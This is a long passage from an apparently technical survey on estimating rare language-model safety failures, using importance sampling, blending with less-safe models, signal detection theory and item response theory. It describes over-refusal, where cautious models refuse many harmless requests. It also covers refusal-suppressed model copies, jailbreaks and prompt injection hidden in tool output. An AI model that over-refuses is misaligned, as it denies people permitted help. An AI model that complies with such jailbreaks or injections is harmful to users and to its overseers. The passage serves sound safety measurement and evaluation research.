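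*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies the same problem for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. One method it examines splits the model's final activations into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then recombines parts from different prompts. A thousand prompts give a million combinations, so the method can estimate the probability of events too rare to appear in the original sample. However, it treats the two parts as independent, although the calculation ensures only that they are uncorrelated. If the target token's part is large only on prompts that favour some other token even more, recombination will count successes that no real prompt produces.

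Importance sampling avoids this by drawing from a distribution in which the rare event is common and then correcting for the change. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply it to whole replies. They make an unsafe copy of the model by adding a vector to its activations that suppresses refusal, sample replies from the copy, and have a judge label them. Each harmful reply counts with the weight

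weight = P(reply | original model) / P(reply | unsafe copy)

A harmful reply's weight is its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the copy. Teacher forcing gives both probabilities. Safe replies have a weight of zero, and the average weight over all replies sampled from the copy estimates the original model's failure rate. For example, a harmful reply with a log-probability of −40 in the copy and −49 in the original has a weight of e^−9, or about 0.00012.

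With 500 samples, the method can estimate failure rates of around one in 10,000, where ordinary sampling would usually find no failures. Overall, it matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It needs access to the model's weights, and it can miss a kind of harm that the unsafe copy rarely produces.

The same paper shows why such estimates are necessary. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful replies to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. After 10,000 samples per request, Llama had given at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them and Qwen to 63.9%. Some of these could be judging errors, since a judge that wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000 would make a model that always replied safely appear to fail on 63% of requests. Judging errors probably don't explain most of the result, because the figure for Olmo-3-7B under the same judge was 17.9%.

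### Extrapolating from a blend of two models

Pernice and Aranguri use a less safe model differently in their 2026 post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (a rollout is one complete sampled response). They blend the logits of the original model with those of its less safe variant at every token:

blended logits = α × original + (1 − α) × less safe

At α = 0 the blend is the less safe model, and at α = 1 it is the original. The researchers measure how often the blend complies with a harmful request at values of α where compliance is common. They then fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate, using only rates below 50%, and extend it to α = 1. For example, if compliance is 10% at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.75, the line predicts about 0.02% for the original model, or one reply in 4,600.

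The two-option formula shows why a straight line is reasonable. Blending the logits makes the margin change linearly with α. When failures are rare, the failure rate is close to e^(−margin), so its logarithm also changes linearly. The curve bends as the rate approaches 50%, which is consistent with leaving out the higher rates. For full replies, the straight line is only an observed pattern, because they involve many tokens and many ways to comply.

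The experiment used Qwen 3 4B and a version of it without the internal direction that controls refusal. From 200 harmful prompts, Pernice and Aranguri kept those that got no compliant responses in 100 rollouts, then checked which ones got at least one in 100,000. Their method separated the prompts that did from those that didn't as well as ordinary sampling, with up to 30 times fewer rollouts.

The 30-fold saving therefore applies to sorting prompts on one small model. An AUC depends only on the order of the estimates, so all the estimated rates could be ten times too high without changing it. The fitting procedure could push estimates upwards because it stops at the first value of α with no compliant replies. With 100 rollouts, a true rate of 0.5% is either recorded as at least 1% or left out of the fit.

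The method also outperformed importance sampling, the best method in Wu and Hilton's tests. But in that comparison, importance sampling drew samples directly from the less safe model, while Angell and colleagues first tuned their unsafe copy to resemble the original more closely.

Pernice and Aranguri state that the method requires another model in which the behaviour is more common, and that the straight-line relationship may break down in other settings. Developers can easily meet the requirement for refusals, since they keep versions with less safety training. It is harder to meet for a failure such as covert sabotage, which may be rare in every available version.

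An earlier technique from Goodfire, where Aranguri works, exaggerates the difference between two models instead of blending them. It made harmful replies 10 to 300 times more common in models trained partly on bad medical advice. The technique can alert developers to a rare problem, but it doesn't estimate how often the problem will occur in the unmodified model.

### Agents and long trajectories

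For agents, any cutoff for "too unlikely to matter" has to allow for length, because a trajectory (the full sequence of a model's outputs and its tools' responses) can run to hundreds of tokens. Even if each token has a probability of 0.8, a 200-token sequence has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰.

*Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* uses a search that explores trajectories whose probability is above a cutoff. The cutoff for a trajectory of n tokens is the average probability of an n-token opening drawn from the model, multiplied by a small number ε that the tester chooses. The safety score is the share of these trajectories' total probability that falls on safe ones.

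A score of 1 means that every trajectory above the cutoff is safe. The score doesn't cover trajectories below the cutoff, which can hold most of the probability because the cutoff is based on an average that the most likely sequences raise. Suppose each token is a choice between two options with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The probability of a typical 100-token sequence is then about 100,000 times smaller than the average used for the cutoff, so with ε at one in a thousand, the search would exclude it.

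The experiments covered 72 prompts and four open models. On prompts where all four models had behaved safely under greedy decoding, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model had an average score of 0.88, so the search, which took two to six minutes per prompt, found unsafe trajectories that a pass-or-fail test had missed. Scores also differed between defences. On seven cases with malicious instructions hidden in tool output, an instruction not to trust such text raised the average score for Qwen2.5 14B from 0.42 to 0.93.

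These scores are better for comparing systems than for estimating failure rates. The framework counts malformed tool calls as safe, which makes less capable agents look safer. The paper's experimental section also describes the score as the fraction of explored trajectories judged safe. Because the search prioritizes branches that look unsafe, an unweighted fraction could make an agent look much less safe than it would be in use.

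### Assumptions about the tail and about future queries

| Method | Assumption about the tail | Assumption about deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | The straight line continues beyond the ten highest scores | Future queries come from the same distribution as the test |
| Angell and colleagues | The unsafe copy produces every important kind of harm often enough to sample | None for a single query; the same distribution when forecasting for new ones |
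| Pernice and Aranguri | The straight line continues to the original model | The tested prompts or attack procedure resemble real use |
| *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* | Trajectories below the cutoff would not change the verdict | The test tasks and simulated tools resemble real ones |

The assumptions about deployment are probably the weaker ones. Jones and colleagues studied only increases in the number of queries, of at most three orders of magnitude, and note that attackers may adapt to the model. A straight line fitted to ordinary queries can't predict a type of attack unlike any of them.

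Small changes in a request's wording can greatly change a model's estimated failure rate. Angell and colleagues generated 25 ordinary rewordings for each of 309 harmful requests. For one request about spreading prejudice, Phi-4's estimated failure rate rose from about one in a million to 19% under the most harmful rewording. A forecast based on a single wording of each request would miss this variation.

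They also used 30% of the reworded requests to accurately forecast the worst-query risk in the other 70%. But this was an easy test, because they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request would have had versions in both groups, and the second group was only about twice the size of the first.

Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast during deployment with the highest elicitation probability seen so far. This would reduce the mismatch between test and real queries, but the developer would have to score live traffic and would learn about a new attack only after someone had tried it.

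### Warnings within a single response

A margin can also give warning during a reply, before the harmful part appears. Park and colleagues tested this on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 60 harmful requests under each of three kinds of jailbreak. Their score is compliance minus refusal, but its sign is reversed here, so a positive margin favours refusal.

The average margin over the first five tokens separated failed attacks from successful ones with an AUC of 0.771. Searching the replies for refusal keywords reached 0.748, so the margin's main advantage is that it is available early. The margin's AUC varied widely across the 12 combinations of model and attack, from 0.52, barely better than chance, to 0.96.

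Park and colleagues also tested whether the subtraction helps, using 11 of the 12 combinations and averaging over the whole reply. The difference between the two sets of tokens had an AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.594 for their average and 0.622 for refusal tokens alone. The logits of the two sets have a correlation of 0.979, and subtracting one from the other removes this shared movement. The 0.787 is not an early-warning result because it uses the whole reply. In the same subset, the margin over the first five tokens had an AUC of 0.719.

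This is good evidence for using a difference instead of a single score, but it doesn't contradict the finding by Schaeffer and colleagues that wrong options add noise. Subtraction reduces noise when the two terms share most of it, but adds noise when the alternative fluctuates independently.

Park and colleagues also used the margin to stop attacks, replacing a reply with a refusal if the margin had not turned positive within five tokens. This cut the attack success rate from 39.6% to 13.1%, with no false alarms on plain harmless requests. On harmless requests written in the same format as the attacks, the rule wrongly stopped 46.0% of replies. Adding a check before the first token reduced this to 12.6%. The rule did not change the success rate of attacks spread over several turns on any of the four models.

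## Separating recognition of harm from willingness to refuse

The stopping rule that Park and colleagues tested had a drawback that appeared only on harmless requests. Margins measured only on harmful prompts would not reveal it. Those margins can rise because the model has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it has become more willing to refuse any request. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study human perception, separates these two explanations.

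### Hits, false alarms, sensitivity and criterion

When researchers apply the theory to refusals, a harmful request is the signal and a refusal is the response. Refusing a harmful request is a hit, and refusing a harmless one is a false alarm. With H for the hit rate and FA for the false-alarm rate, the two measures are

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.95) is 1.645 and z(0.05) is −1.645. Sensitivity, d′, is zero for a model that refuses harmful and harmless requests equally often, and it grows as the model's refusals better distinguish the two. The criterion, c, is zero when the model complies with harmful requests at the same rate as it refuses harmless ones. Lower values of c mean more refusals.

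Suppose that two models both refuse 95% of harmful requests. The selective model refuses 5% of harmless requests and the cautious one refuses 40%.

| | Selective model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| z(H) | 1.645 | 1.645 |
| z(FA) | −1.645 | −0.253 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 3.29 | 1.90 |
| Criterion c | 0 | −0.70 |

The cautious model refuses 95% of harmful requests partly because it refuses many requests of any kind. If its developer raised the criterion to zero without changing d′, the model would refuse only 83% of harmful requests and still refuse 17% of harmless ones.

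Rates of 0 and 1 make z infinite. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests. A model that refuses all of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests then has a rate of 100.5/101 for both. Its d′ of 0 and c of −2.58 show that it refuses requests whether or not they are harmful.

### The same calculation with margins

A tester can estimate both quantities from margins by scoring refusal against compliance on harmful and harmless requests alike. On harmless requests, a positive margin is an error. Suppose that the margins in each group follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ, and that the model refuses whenever the margin is above zero. Then H is Φ(harmful mean/σ), FA is Φ(harmless mean/σ), and

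d′ = (harmful mean − harmless mean)/σ

c = −(harmful mean + harmless mean)/(2σ)

If training adds k nats to every margin, k cancels out of d′, while c falls by k/σ. The table shows an invented example with a standard deviation of 2 nats.

| Version | Mean margin, harmful | Mean margin, harmless | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | +3 | −3 | 93% | 7% | 3.0 | 0 |
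| After a shift common to both | +5 | −1 | 99% | 31% | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| After better separation | +5 | −3 | 99% | 7% | 4.0 | −0.5 |

The last two versions look identical on harmful prompts alone, so a rising margin on those prompts cannot show that the model recognises harm better. A falling margin is just as ambiguous, which matters because a stricter system prompt may correct a refusal criterion that has drifted but can't restore lost sensitivity to harm.

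The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this without assuming normal distributions. The tester starts with a threshold so high that no margin exceeds it, then lowers it step by step and plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random harmful prompt has a higher margin than a random harmless one. Shifting every margin by the same amount moves the model's operating point along the curve without changing the curve. If both distributions are normal with equal spread, d′ equals √2 × z(AUC), so the example's d′ of 3.0 corresponds to an AUC of 0.98.

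A simpler check is to compare the changes in the two means. Azizi and colleagues subtracted the change on 100 harmless prompts from the change on 200 harmful ones. In three comparisons, running fewer loops lowered the refusal margin by 0.25 to 0.88 nats more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones (signs reversed from the paper). Another comparison showed no clear difference. This rules out the same shift on both kinds of prompt in those three comparisons, but it doesn't measure sensitivity, because if training doubled every margin, the gap between the means would double while d′ and the AUC stayed the same.

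### Choosing the harmless prompts

Both measures depend on which harmless requests the tester picks. Almost any model can tell a request for a bomb recipe from one for a bread recipe, so easy harmless prompts inflate d′. These prompts also hide a falling criterion, because their margins are so far below zero that a moderate shift produces no false alarms.

Researchers therefore choose harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *Silent Alarm* (2026) pairs 313 dangerous prompts with 320 harmless ones containing alarming vocabulary. For the harmless prompts, it measures only refusals, because its harm grader often marks sensible answers to them as harmful. Closer matching makes the test harder. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) cites an experiment by Schwarz in which classifiers reading a model's activations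 had an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.69 when distinguishing harmful from harmless requests about the same topic. A high AUC on unmatched prompts may partly reflect differences in topic or vocabulary.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, show that refusal rates on harmful requests can be misleading by themselves. They sent 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless but risky-sounding ones to 17 open models, testing some with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 22 settings. They then sent the same requests with a blank white image attached. The image clearly moved the criterion for refusing in 17 settings, making ten stricter and seven looser. In all 14 settings where refusal rates changed clearly on both sets of requests, the two rates moved in the same direction.

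| Model | Harmful refused, text only → with image | Harmless refused, text only → with image | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 90.1% → 96.8% | 40.0% → 74.1% | −0.34 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, "Clean" version | 61.8% → 29.3% | 20.9% → 4.8% | +0.01 |
| MiMo-VL-7B, reasoning on | 90.7% → 71.0% | 22.9% → 3.0% | +0.36 |
| Pixtral-12B | 48.2% → 23.8% | 3.6% → 4.2% | −0.75 |

With the image, Qwen refused more harmful requests and the other three models refused fewer. Yet sensitivity (d′), the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, fell for Qwen, rose for MiMo and hardly changed for LLaVA. Only Pixtral refused fewer harmful requests and also lost sensitivity. Across the 22 settings, d′ showed no clear change in 11, fell in eight and rose in three. Sensitivity and criterion help to explain a change in the pass rate, but LLaVA and MiMo were still more dangerous with the image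 because they answered more harmful requests.

### System prompts and the criterion

System prompts are the easiest way to make a deployed model more careful. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested whether system prompts improve discrimination or only raise the number of refusals. They wrote prompts in eight families, each with a different priority: answering, refusing, asking for clarification, relying on evidence, respecting the hierarchy of instructions, distrusting quoted text, offering safe help, or treating harmful text as material to analyse. Each family had three levels of clarity and three wordings per level, for 72 prompts. The vaguest prompts only named a priority, explicit ones stated when it applied, and the most detailed added a fallback for uncertain cases.

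Ten open models answered 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under every prompt. Three frontier models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered only 28 to 30 requests. A judge model received each reply without the request or system prompt. The analysis calculated d′ and c for 312 combinations of model, prompt family and clarity.

The table gives partial eta squared for each factor. This is the share of variation the factor explains, out of what the other factors leave unexplained.

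| Factor | Effect on d′ | Effect on c |
|---|---|---|
| Model | .914 | .942 |
| Prompt family | .080 | .286 |
| Clarity | .014 (not significant) | .188 |

Prompts that prioritised refusal gave the lowest average criterion, 0.302, and prompts that prioritised answering gave the highest, 0.553. All 13 models had a lower criterion when prompts prioritised refusal. At a d′ of 2.4, close to the study's average, lowering the criterion from 0.553 to 0.302 would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 74% to 82%, and refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 7%. Clearer instructions also lowered the criterion, from 0.506 for vague prompts to 0.363 for those with a fallback, while d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

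The prompt family had some effect on sensitivity. Average d′ was 2.46 for prompts that prioritised answering and 2.25 for those that prioritised evidence, a gap of 0.21. The gap in the criterion, c, was 0.25, but c is half of a sum, so the gap must be doubled to 0.50 to put it on the same scale as d′. The criterion therefore moved more than sensitivity did, but a tester still could not treat d′ as fixed.

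The evidence on frontier models is weak because the set of requests that all 13 models answered contains only 8 unsafe and 20 safe ones. With a single system prompt, a model that handled all 28 correctly would have a d′ of 3.57 after the log-linear correction, and one missed refusal would lower it to 2.95. Gupta and Tanwisuth pooled replies to nine prompts per family, which raises the maximum to 5.24 without adding any requests. The gap between Gemini's d′ of 4.08 and Claude's 2.88 is therefore poor evidence that Gemini discriminates better between safe and unsafe requests.

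The main comparison is more robust. Prompt family affected c more than d′, both for the ten open models with the full set of requests (.360 versus .063) and for all 13 models on the 28 shared requests (.215 versus .060).

### Measuring when models act

A criterion (c) measured on one test doesn't transfer easily to another. If a new set of harmless requests sounds riskier, the same model refuses more of them and its c falls. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, tried to solve this with questions that have a calculated amount of evidence for acting. Their test, FlipAct, covers whether an action is warranted, which matters for agents, but it doesn't cover refusals.

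Each of its 1,880 questions describes a physical situation and a tool, and asks whether using the tool is wise. A humidifier brings a very dry room two steps closer to normal and takes a dangerously wet one two steps further away, so the questions score +2 and −2. If E is this score, Dong and colleagues fit each model's rate of answering "Yes" with

P(Yes) = 1/(1 + e^(−a(E − τ)))

The slope a corresponds to sensitivity and the crossing point τ to the criterion. When τ is positive, the model outputs "Yes" less often than the evidence warrants.

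In tests of 44 open models, sensitivity rose with size within a family, from 0.34 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 0.58 for the 32-billion-parameter one. Size did not determine the criterion, however. Two releases of the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small had crossing points of +2.18 and −1.10, so the earlier one was reluctant to act and the later one was too ready to act.

FlipAct also gives the most direct evidence that training can move the criterion without affecting sensitivity. Dong and colleagues steered four models towards acting by adding a vector to their activations, then trained each original model to imitate its steered copy. All four became readier to act, on FlipAct and on other benchmarks. On the five benchmarks where they could calculate an AUC from the log-probabilities of the answers, it never changed by more than 0.02. This is close to the common shift in the invented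 example. The training raised accuracy where a model had been too reluctant to act and usually lowered it where the model had been too ready.

A smooth curve describes responses on the fixed scale poorly, because the models responded to whether an action helped but hardly to how much. In 9 of the 21 models with the most reliable fits, the rate of "Yes" never reached 50%, so their crossing points are extrapolations. Some of the reluctance to act was a preference for the word "No". Dong and colleagues reversed the question so that "No" meant acting, and found that four models strongly preferred "No" but had little reluctance to act. The FlipAct criterion was also almost uncorrelated with the criterion on When2Call, a test of tool use, which is a reason for caution about describing a model by a single refusal-strictness factor.

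### Models that predict their own refusals

A tester without access to log-probabilities can ask the model whether it would refuse a request. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, did this with 300 requests and two paraphrases of each, then sent the same requests in a fresh conversation to see whether the model refused. Here the signal is an actual refusal, and the response is the model's prediction of one.

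| Model | d′ | c | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 93.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | −0.86 | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | +0.33 | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | +0.18 | 88.9% |

Llama's predictions separated refusals from compliance much better than GPT-5.2's did, but fewer of them were correct because Llama predicted refusal too often. A developer could improve Llama's accuracy by discounting some of its refusal predictions. GPT-5.2 had less of this bias to correct.

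Self-prediction was least reliable on requests that a model refused only some of the time, where d′ fell to between 0.5 and 2.1. An early warning would be most useful for these requests. Part of the drop is unavoidable, since no single prediction can always match a reply that varies. Confidence ratings helped for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose most confident predictions were 98.3% correct and covered 85% of cases. Llama's most confident predictions were only 76.3% correct.

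### Does anything move the criterion alone?

Signal detection theory assumes that some changes, such as a new incentive to say "yes", move only the criterion. Temperature seems a natural candidate for such a change in language models. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this in a preregistered study. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered factual questions at seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials. The study treated correct answers as the signal and the length-normalised log-probability of the model's answer as the evidence.

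The prediction failed. The criterion moved as expected, but the AUC rose by 0.071 to 0.146 between the lowest and highest temperatures, far beyond the preregistered limit of 0.016. The AUC rose because temperature changed which answers the models wrote and how widely their scores spread, not because the models had become more knowledgeable. One model's accuracy fell from 59.2% to 33.6% while its AUC rose. Temperature would not change the sign or ranking of margins between two answer letters, because dividing both logits by the temperature divides every margin by the same number.

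Cacioli also found that, under teacher forcing, correct answers taken from the dataset scored much higher than randomly chosen wrong answers, but in most conditions no higher than wrong answers the model had written itself. A model gives high probability to its own phrasing, which can hide the extra probability it gives an answer for being correct. Safety margins that compare a stock refusal with a harmful reply in the model's own words could have the same bias.

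Stated base rates are a cleaner test because the tester can keep the scored texts fixed. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) asked six open base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a human or an AI. The score was the log-probability of "AI" minus that of "human". Some of the questions came after a statement that 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI.

Raising the stated share moved the criterion in 48 of 72 comparisons, always towards "AI". In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both shares, so the criterion could hardly move. d′ also changed, by 0.14 on average and in no consistent direction, and the change was statistically clear in 28 comparisons. In the 14 comparisons where the answers varied enough at both shares, the criterion moved clearly every time and d′ only three times. So the assumption is approximately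 right, but a tester shouldn't read much into a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 in d′ between two prompts.

Laubrock's margins also show that the shift isn't always the same for every text. An ideal observer would add 2.77 nats to every text's score when the stated share rose from 20% to 80%. The base models added 0.18 to 1.40 nats, and each added nearly the same amount to every text. Five of the six post-trained models added 3.67 to 10.93 nats, and the amount varied between texts with a standard deviation of up to 3.14. Variation that large can change the order of the texts, which a shift in the criterion alone can't do. Deployed models are post-trained, so testers should check the whole distribution of shifts across texts before they attribute a change to the criterion.

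### Unequal spreads

The formula for d′ also assumes that margins vary equally in both groups. Suppose harmless margins average −3 nats with a standard deviation of 2, and harmful ones average +3 with a standard deviation of 4. The model refuses 77% of harmful requests and 7% of harmless ones, so d′ is 2.25. Adding 2 nats to every margin raises the rates to 89% and 31%, and d′ falls to 1.75. The model appears to have lost sensitivity, even though the order of the prompts hasn't changed.

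A measure called d_a corrects for this. Its s is the standard deviation of the harmless margins divided by that of the harmful ones:

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(FA)]

In the example s is 0.5, and d_a is 1.90 both before and after the shift. (Cacioli prints the formula with s multiplying z(H), which is correct only if s is the inverse ratio.)

To estimate s, a tester plots z(H) against z(FA) at many thresholds and takes the slope of the line. Cacioli found slopes well below 1 at every temperature, including about 0.52 to 0.65 for the two instruction-tuned models on one of the two question sets. These slopes describe confidence in factual answers, so the ratio for refusals could differ. But Gupta and Tanwisuth assume equal spreads, as do Zhang and colleagues, and some of the small changes in d′ that the two papers report could be side effects of a moving criterion.

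Margins give the whole ROC curve, whereas a count of refusals on the same requests gives only one point, which isn't enough to estimate the slope. Margins also remain informative when the model's answers don't vary. In 23 of 36 conditions, Laubrock's models gave the same answer to more than 95% of texts, but their margins still ranked the texts, sometimes in the wrong order. This is an advantage over pass rates if the margins track what the model writes.

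### Replies that are neither refusal nor compliance

Signal detection theory requires each reply to be classified as a yes or a no, but many replies are neither. Gupta and Tanwisuth sorted 2.4 million replies into six types: compliance, refusal, clarifying questions, safe help, following higher-priority instructions, and treating quoted text as data. Clarifying questions made up about a third of replies. The calculation of d′ counted everything except an outright refusal as a non-refusal, so a model that responded to a harmful request by asking what the user intended, or by suggesting a safe alternative, was recorded as missing the harm.

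This can make a careful model look insensitive. Prompts that prioritised clarification raised the share of clarifying questions from 32.3% to 47.4% and had one of the lower average d′ values, at 2.28. The scoring rule may explain part of that low value. The problem will grow as developers train models to give safe completions, which offer the harmless part of the help a user asked for.

Judges also have trouble labelling these replies. One human rater checked 105 replies from the frontier models. The automatic judge agreed with the rater on 18 of the 21 replies the rater called refusals, but on only 5 of the 27 the rater called safe help. It labelled most of the other 22 as compliance, which doesn't affect d′ because safe help and compliance both count as non-refusals. But it labelled six as refusals, and those labels do affect d′.

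Counting partial refusals as refusals can reverse a ranking of models. Gondil counted them this way, and GPT-5.2 predicted its own behaviour more accurately than Llama. When only full refusals counted, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%, while Llama's barely changed and was now higher, at 79.7%. Testers should calculate d′ under both definitions and report any conclusion that depends on which one they use.

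### Recognition that doesn't reach the reply

A low d′ shows that refusals separate the requests poorly, but the model's activations may still separate them well. Laubrock found a large gap like this in judgements of authorship. Simple classifiers trained on the models' activations distinguished human from AI texts with a median d′ of 1.35 to 3.70, depending on the type of text, while the d′ of the models' own answers was often near zero or negative.

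Safety researchers hope to use such internal information to catch harmful requests that a model would answer. Mishra and colleagues tested 38 ways of reading activations in 15 open models, using requests with new wordings, persuasive framing and jailbreak-style wrappers. They set each reading's alarm threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless requests as the model had refused, then compared the share of harmful requests the reading flagged with the share the model refused. This method doesn't assume normal distributions, and it suits any comparison between a margin and a count of refusals.

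Readings taken just before the reply identified 44% of harmful requests, while refusals identified 32%. But these readings correlated with each model's decision to refuse, and some of the gain came from refusals that the keyword search had missed. Readings taken at the end of the user's request were largely independent of that decision, but they identified fewer harmful requests than refusals did.

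Mishra and colleagues measured refusal on a graded scale, using the probability that a reply opens with a typical refusal word, which is close to a first-token margin. Such a score can outperform a count of refusals because it also registers near-refusals. But it can't detect a harmful request that the model is fully willing to answer, because any framing that makes refusal less likely also lowers the score.

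## Estimating a latent safety trait from many test items

Refusal counts give every harmful request equal weight, although some are much harder for a model to refuse than others. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams, estimates both the difficulty of each item and the ability of each test-taker. In safety research, the test-takers are language models, the items are prompts, and a safe reply counts as a correct answer. The "ability" here is a latent trait, such as a tendency to refuse, which researchers infer from the whole pattern of replies.

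### The two-parameter logistic model

The most common version gives the chance that a model passes an item as

P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b))

where σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The model's trait level is θ, usually on a scale where the models in the study average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The difficulty b is the trait level at which a model passes the item half the time. The discrimination a is how sharply passing depends on the trait around that level.

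Suppose that further training lowers a model's θ from 2 to 1. The table shows two invented items.

| Item | b | a | P(pass) at θ = 2 | P(pass) at θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a phishing email | −1 | 1 | 95% | 88% |
| The same request disguised as a scene in a novel | 1.5 | 2 | 73% | 27% |

The disguised request gives a much clearer warning, because its difficulty is close to the model's trait level and its discrimination is higher.

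The function σ also converts a two-option margin into the chance of a safe reply at temperature 1, so a(θ − b) plays the same role as a margin. For these items it falls from 3 nats to 2 and from 1 nat to −1. A tester who records pass or fail gets one random draw whose odds depend on that number. A tester who scores both options can read the number itself, plus some noise ε with a standard deviation of s:

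m = a(θ − b) + ε

### How much more a margin reveals

Fisher information measures how precisely a response pins down θ. It adds up across independent items, and the standard error of θ is about 1 divided by the square root of the total. For both kinds of response, it equals the squared slope of the expected response against θ, divided by the response's variance. A pass-or-fail result has a slope of aP(1 − P) and a variance of P(1 − P), while a margin has a slope of a and a variance of s²:

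information from pass or fail = a²P(1 − P)

information from a margin = a²/s²

With a and s both equal to 1, the comparison is as follows.

| a(θ − b) | P(pass) | Pass or fail | Margin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 50% | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |
| 2.2 nats | 90% | 0.09 | 1 | 11 |
| 4.6 nats | 99% | 0.0099 | 1 | about 100 |

A tester would need 25 margins to estimate θ with a standard error of 0.2. The same precision would take 100 pass-or-fail results on items that the model passes half the time, or about 2,500 on items that it passes 99% of the time. Margins help most on items that a model almost always passes, but they are also hardest to check against written replies on those items.

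The table assumes that the model samples its replies. If it decodes greedily instead and ε is normal, a margin carries 1.6 times as much information as a pass/fail result when the average margin is zero, and about 20,000 times as much when the average margin is 4.6 nats.

### Quirks that repeated runs don't remove

Some of the noise in a margin changes when the tester repeats the measurement, for example with another wording of the refusal. The rest is a fixed quirk of one model on one item. A model might refuse to discuss every poison except one pesticide that its training data covered in gardening advice. Averaging many runs doesn't remove this quirk, because it is the same in all of them. If u is the standard deviation of the quirks, e is that of the remaining noise, and the tester averages R runs, the information per item is

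a²/(u² + e²/R)

With a = 1, u = 2 and e = 1, a single run of one item gives information of 0.20, and unlimited runs give 0.25. Adding items helps far more, since a second item doubles the information.

Quirks also shrink the margin's advantage over sampled pass-or-fail results. With the same values and one run per item, the ratio falls from 4 to about 2 at an average margin of zero, and from about 100 to about 8 at 4.6 nats. The drop is larger at 4.6 nats because quirks push some items' margins close to or below zero, which makes failures common enough to count.

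Exam designers have long known about this problem. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives their standard formula for the reliability of a test. In it, the variance from people doing unusually well or badly on particular items shrinks only as the number of items grows. Extra raters don't reduce this variance, and extra runs wouldn't either, but a tester needs some repeated runs to measure it. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) notes that a study that runs each combination of model, task and supporting software only once can't separate effects specific to that combination from random variation between runs.

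*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), the largest IRT study of safety, suggests that models' quirks on individual items are substantial. It collected one reply per item from 192 models on eight benchmarks, at temperature zero. A 40-item test could not tell 41 pairs of models apart on any benchmark, yet these pairs disagreed on a median of 1,052 items, about a fifth of the total. The two-parameter IRT model treats these disagreements as chance. If they were, a model would disagree with itself about as often when rerun. On Do-Not-Answer, a benchmark of harmful requests, rerun models changed their result on a median of only 2.8% of items. On TruthfulQA, the figure was 25%, partly because small changes in wording could push a reply across the automatic judge's threshold.

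### What eight safety benchmarks measure

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a separate two-parameter model to each benchmark, which gave every model up to eight trait levels. They then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain the correlations, on the 134 models with complete data. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. They named the three factors after the benchmarks in each group:

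- Refusal strictness combines HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, which all reward refusing harmful requests, with OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful.
- Truthfulness combines TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer.
- Contextual harm combines AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, and Health-ORSC, a health benchmark.

Trait levels on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89 with each other and at −0.67 to −0.77 with those on OR-Bench-Hard. Models that refused more harmful requests therefore tended to refuse more harmless ones too, as they would if they differed mainly in their criterion for refusing.

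The third factor is the least certain. When the researchers fitted all items at once, two dimensions scored best on a measure that penalises extra parameters, and they treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion. The three groups also match how the benchmarks score replies. All four benchmarks in the first group use language models as judges, the second group uses other trained scoring models, and the third uses keyword matching. Some of the structure may therefore come from the scoring methods, which would explain why AdvBench was grouped with a health benchmark instead of the other harmful requests.

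Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026), which used 100 models and 16 benchmarks, six of them tests of reasoning, also found more than one dimension, with safety and general reasoning dominant. BBQ, a social bias test that researchers usually count as a safety benchmark, correlated 0.85 with reasoning and −0.06 with safety. A falling BBQ score could therefore mean that a model has become worse at following a story, even if it relies on stereotypes no more than before.

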